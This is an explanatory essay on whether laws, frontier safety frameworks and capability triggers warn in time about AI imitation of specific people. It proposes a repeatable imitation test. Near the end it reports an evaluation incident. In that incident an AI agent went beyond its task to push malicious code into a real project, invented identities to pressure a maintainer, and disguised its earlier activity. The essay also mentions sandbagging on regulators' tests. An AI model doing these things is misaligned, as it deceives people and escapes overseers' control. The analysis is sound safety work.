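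The law also applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. A standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For the Llama model that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned, with eight billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23},$$

which is about 140 times too small. Even the European threshold of $10^{25}$ is about 14 times higher.

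New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is modelled largely on the Californian law and seems no more likely to cover impersonation. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to address catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary impersonation fraud either. Other laws do apply to the fraudster, including those against fraud and identity theft. The EU's AI Act separately requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, though criminals are unlikely to comply.

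| Document | Date | Is persuasion tracked? | Does it test impersonation of specific people? | What follows at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* | December 2023 | Yes, at four levels | No | No release if still high after safeguards; no further development if still critical |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | April 2025 | No | No | No threshold for persuasion |
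| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | In use in 2026 | Named, but without tiers | No | No threshold; relies mainly on monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Yes, as an exploratory threshold | No | Stronger security, and a safety case before public release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | February 2026 | No | No | No threshold for persuasion |
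| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | February 2025 | Only as large-scale fraud | No | No release, or no further development |
| xAI, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* | June 2026 | Named as a risk domain | No; the April system card used a codeword game | The April system card set no cut-off score for the game |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | July 2025 | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Not specifically required | No release until the risk is acceptable |
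| California, SB 53 | In force January 2026 | No | Not required | The developer follows its own framework |

### A kind of misuse or a dangerous capability

Developers have a reasonable case for treating impersonation as misuse. A model can't usually tell Ruth's request from a fraudster's, but a company that monitors how people use its service might notice, for example, that one account has asked for the same payment message in the names of fifty executives. Google also argues that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself, which is why it doesn't recommend the most expensive security for models that reach its threshold. One such defence is for a firm to call Ruth back before paying.

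When judging how much risk a new model adds, both OpenAI and Google allow themselves to consider what other companies' models can already do. Since a small, free model can imitate people fairly well, a developer could honestly conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk.

Mowshowitz accepts that responding to persuasion is partly up to society, but he doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He had considered the persuasion category one of the best parts of the original framework, partly because other companies had nothing like it. He objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept it as a research category. His argument is about persuasion powerful enough to move almost anyone, so it applies only indirectly to an impersonator who needs to obtain just one payment.

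Monitoring covers only the developer's own service. OpenAI can't see what someone does with a free model on a home computer, and Shi and colleagues needed nothing more for their imitations. Monitoring is also likely to miss small frauds, because a request to make an email sound more like the user's earlier messages looks like ordinary editing unless there are fifty like it.

Refusals don't solve this problem either. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor. But a fraudster doesn't need to ask for anything plainly harmful. Models can also refuse less often when they carry out tasks than when they chat. xAI found that Grok 4.20 complied with almost no harmful requests in chat but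 with 30% in a test of multi-step tasks that included fraud.

The developers' case is therefore a fairly strong argument against withholding models, since a threshold at one company wouldn't remove the free models that criminals can already use, but a much weaker argument against testing. OpenAI's research categories show that a company can study a capability without promising to restrict it, and Google has published the materials for its manipulation studies so that others can repeat them. A developer could adapt those materials to test whether a model can imitate volunteers, using messages they lend, in chats with their consenting friends. Publishing the pass rate with each new model would show whether imitation was improving, even if the company never withheld a release because of it.

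## Whether safeguards triggered by general ability come too late

If no major developer measures how well its models imitate a particular person, any warning that imitation has improved must come from something else that developers or governments measure. At present, they mostly measure the amount of computation used to train a model, or the model's ability at demanding general work such as AI research. In the argument about timing, premise 4 is that safeguards wait for signals like these, and premise 5 is that they therefore come too late. A test of the harm itself would be a third kind of trigger.

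| Trigger | Earliest time to measure it | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Cheap to estimate, and outsiders may be able to check it | Small models, including fine-tuned ones |
| General or research ability | Once the model works | Relevant to many dangers at once | Harms that need little general ability |
| The specific harm, here imitating a known person | Once testers have fine-tuned the model and found judges | Measures the thing people are worried about | Every other harm |

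### Counting the computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations (single additions or multiplications). Its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has verified the assumption that this threshold separates riskier models from safer ones. In the United States the usual threshold is $10^{26}$. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives decent reasons for measuring computation, including that a developer can estimate it before building the model, but advises against relying on this measure alone.

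The small Llama model behind the best imitator in the experiment by Shi and colleagues took only about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, far below both lines. Fine-tuning hardly changes the total. The largest sets of messages averaged 8.3 million tokens and the model went through them three times. At six operations per parameter per token, that adds at most

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 3 \times (8.3 \times 10^6) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$$

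operations, or about one part in 600,000. A rule that counted fine-tuning would therefore miss the imitator too.

A better imitator could also stay well below the thresholds. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama was, could have about 110 billion parameters before it reached the European threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller model among four known ways to get advanced capabilities without crossing a threshold, and finds that no existing regime imposes duties based on the computation people use to run a model.

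Governments could lower the threshold, but one low enough to cover this Llama model would also cover many harmless models of similar size. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined a related idea, restricting how much computing power people can get. The paper estimated the computing power a criminal would need for campaigns based on real cases, including voice-clone fraud and spear-phishing, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older Nvidia chips, costing a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customer calls took more computing power than the frauds, so a limit would block this work before it was strict enough to prevent the frauds.

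Puri admits that nobody has fully proven that models this small can carry out the campaigns. The results for text imitation are partial evidence that they can, though only for short chats. He also found that the model size needed to reach a given middling score on a set of general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. If that continued and the amount of training data stayed the same, a level of ability that now takes $10^{26}$ operations would take $10^{25}$ a year later. Developers may have tuned their models to those tests, so the real fall could be smaller.

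Defenders of these thresholds can fairly say that they were never about impersonation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the American threshold should rise over time, so that it affects only a few of the most advanced systems. On that view, the rule should miss a small Llama model. But a rising threshold gives poor warning of impersonation, because it would move further out of reach of small models even as they got better. Limits on computing power might still restrain harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance, but writing to fifty bookkeepers in Ruth's name takes very little computing power.

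### Measuring research ability

Tests of general ability at least measure what a model can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) spent ten working days testing it on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. METR mainly wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. A model could do very well on such tests without anyone learning whether it can write like Ruth.

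This kind of trigger may already have gone off. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was moving roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

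The date is uncertain, though. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra herself wants far more and better evidence.

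Even if Cotra is right, Shi and colleagues ran their chats in early 2025, at least a year and a half before METR's assessment. Fairly convincing imitation in a three-minute chat with an acquaintance therefore came first, as premise 5 requires.

But a safeguard's lateness only matters if acting sooner would have helped. If the research threshold had been reached in 2024 and Anthropic had responded by guarding its models more closely, anyone could still have downloaded Llama, and the bookkeeper would have been no safer. The better complaint is probably that these safeguards target other dangers, and triggering them earlier wouldn't change that.

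### When general ability comes first

A single date for impersonation hides the differences between audiences. Let $t_a$ be the time at which an imitation can convince audience $a$, $t_g$ the time at which the general trigger goes off, and $\ell$ the time that safeguards then take to work. The safeguards are late for that audience if

$$t_g + \ell > t_a.$$

$t_a$ has probably passed for a bookkeeper reading one chat message, but it may not come for some time for Ruth's sister, who can ask whatever she likes. In her case, the order could be the reverse of the one claimed in the argument.

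General ability has risen quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When adding an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its test tasks couldn't give reliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits the news site The Information with the headline figures of tasks lasting about a working week and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

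No published text imitation convinces a person's acquaintances as often as the real person does, and forensic software rejected nearly all the imitations by several leading models from January 2026. On this evidence, AI that can do days of skilled programming may have arrived before AI that can pass for a particular woman through an evening's chat with her sister.

A possible reason is that METR's tasks require little prior context. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human experts get roughly the same instructions as the model. METR compares these experts to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project. Nearly everything Ruth's sister might ask about depends on years of shared background, which a model can't work out from being good at programming.

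The figure of a week may overstate what the models can do. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that models can handle only far shorter pieces of it. According to OpenAI figures in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Some of the improvement could come from employees changing which tasks they gave the agents.

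Judgement is also lagging. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed for them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation is more like a mathematician choosing what to prove next than like programming. So anyone who thinks full imitation needs general intelligence can reply that general intelligence hasn't arrived yet, so the failures of imitation are what they would expect.

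The evidence on imitation is weaker still. The chat experiments mostly used models from 2024, and the forensic tests of newer models gave them only a few samples of each person's writing. Developers have spent heavily on making models better at programming, while the best imitations in the chat experiments came from a university team with a very small budget. The reversal might disappear if someone fine-tuned a current frontier model on a full archive of one person's writing and tested it on that person's family.

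### An impersonator that acts for itself

So far, most impersonators have been human fraudsters using a model to write. An AI agent that impersonated someone in pursuit of its own task would also have to do the planning. Planning takes general ability, so a safeguard triggered by general ability is more likely to activate in time in that case.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, saw something close to this in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge on a simulated network in which agents could also use the real internet. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited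 its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

The agent invented these identities rather than impersonating people the maintainer knew, so the maintainer had no real voice or shared history to compare them with. But the agent did much of the work that a human fraudster does in the cases of cloned executives. If it had tried to pose as one of the maintainer's colleagues, it could probably have found plenty of that person's writing, because open-source developers discuss much of their work in public.

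The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Both judged the code itself, but they might have looked at it less closely if it had come under a trusted colleague's name. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

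AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among the 43 with Mythos 5 and one among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by legitimate means. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later ones picked up. Still, nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and some went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

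AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, leaves open how far Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was real. Scientific American asked AISI for interviews and got none, so the public account relies largely on AISI's own investigation. But AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

AI agents might also deceive the people who oversee them, which is a broader problem and doesn't depend on imitating anyone.

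### What an early warning would need

One experiment can show that a model fools people today, but to give warning, researchers need to track whether models are getting better at it by repeating the test under the same conditions. A public body could recruit thirty volunteers willing to lend their messages, along with a colleague, a friend and a close relative of each. It could then fine-tune every new model on the same number of messages per volunteer, say 500 and then 10,000, because a higher score might otherwise only reflect more training data.

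The judges would need to be free to ask anything, including what they got for their last birthday and where the other person is right now. They would also chat with the real volunteer, because people sometimes mistake a real friend for an impersonator. The results for colleagues, friends and relatives would have to stay separate, since an average could hide when impersonations start to fool relatives.

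Judges will learn more about AI between rounds, and the volunteers' old messages will go out of date. Including one old imitator in every round would help account for these changes. If its pass rate fell from 44% to 35% while a new model scored 44%, the new model would be better than the old one, even though the reported pass rate was still 44%.

Such a test would also have to be larger than most so far. Reliably detecting a rise from 44% to 54% takes about 390 conversations with each system, and more if many of them involve the same volunteer. Shi and colleagues had 108 conversations with their best imitator, enough to detect a rise of about 19 points. Smaller improvements from one round to the next could easily go unnoticed.

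The warning level also has to be below the level that would do serious harm. If pass rates were rising by 10 points a year and companies needed 18 months to change their payment rules, the warning level would have to be 15 points lower than the harmful one. Nobody yet knows how fast pass rates will rise or how long companies will need.

Puri supports tests of specific capabilities but warns that they go out of date, and that a dishonest developer could make a model do badly on a regulator's test while keeping the dangerous ability. Both problems seem smaller for impersonation tests than for most others. Human judges can think of new questions, and a tester who downloads a free model and fine-tunes it has less need to trust its developer. Testing free models also matters because a programme that covered only new releases from the largest companies would have missed the best imitator so far.

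The AISI incident is a reason to run such tests carefully. An imitator with open internet access and a volunteer's message history could contact the volunteer's real friends. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access and to monitor its evaluations as they run. But cutting off all access would make the imitator less convincing than one a criminal might use, since it couldn't look up last night's football results. Testers could give it a copy of the day's news instead.

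If the warning comes after thousands of people have downloaded a free model, nobody can withdraw it. The useful response would mostly be to tell people which groups can no longer reliably spot an impersonation. If colleagues can be fooled, employers could require staff to call back before changing a supplier's bank details. If close relatives can be fooled, families would need to know that a message can sound exactly like someone they love and still not be from that person.
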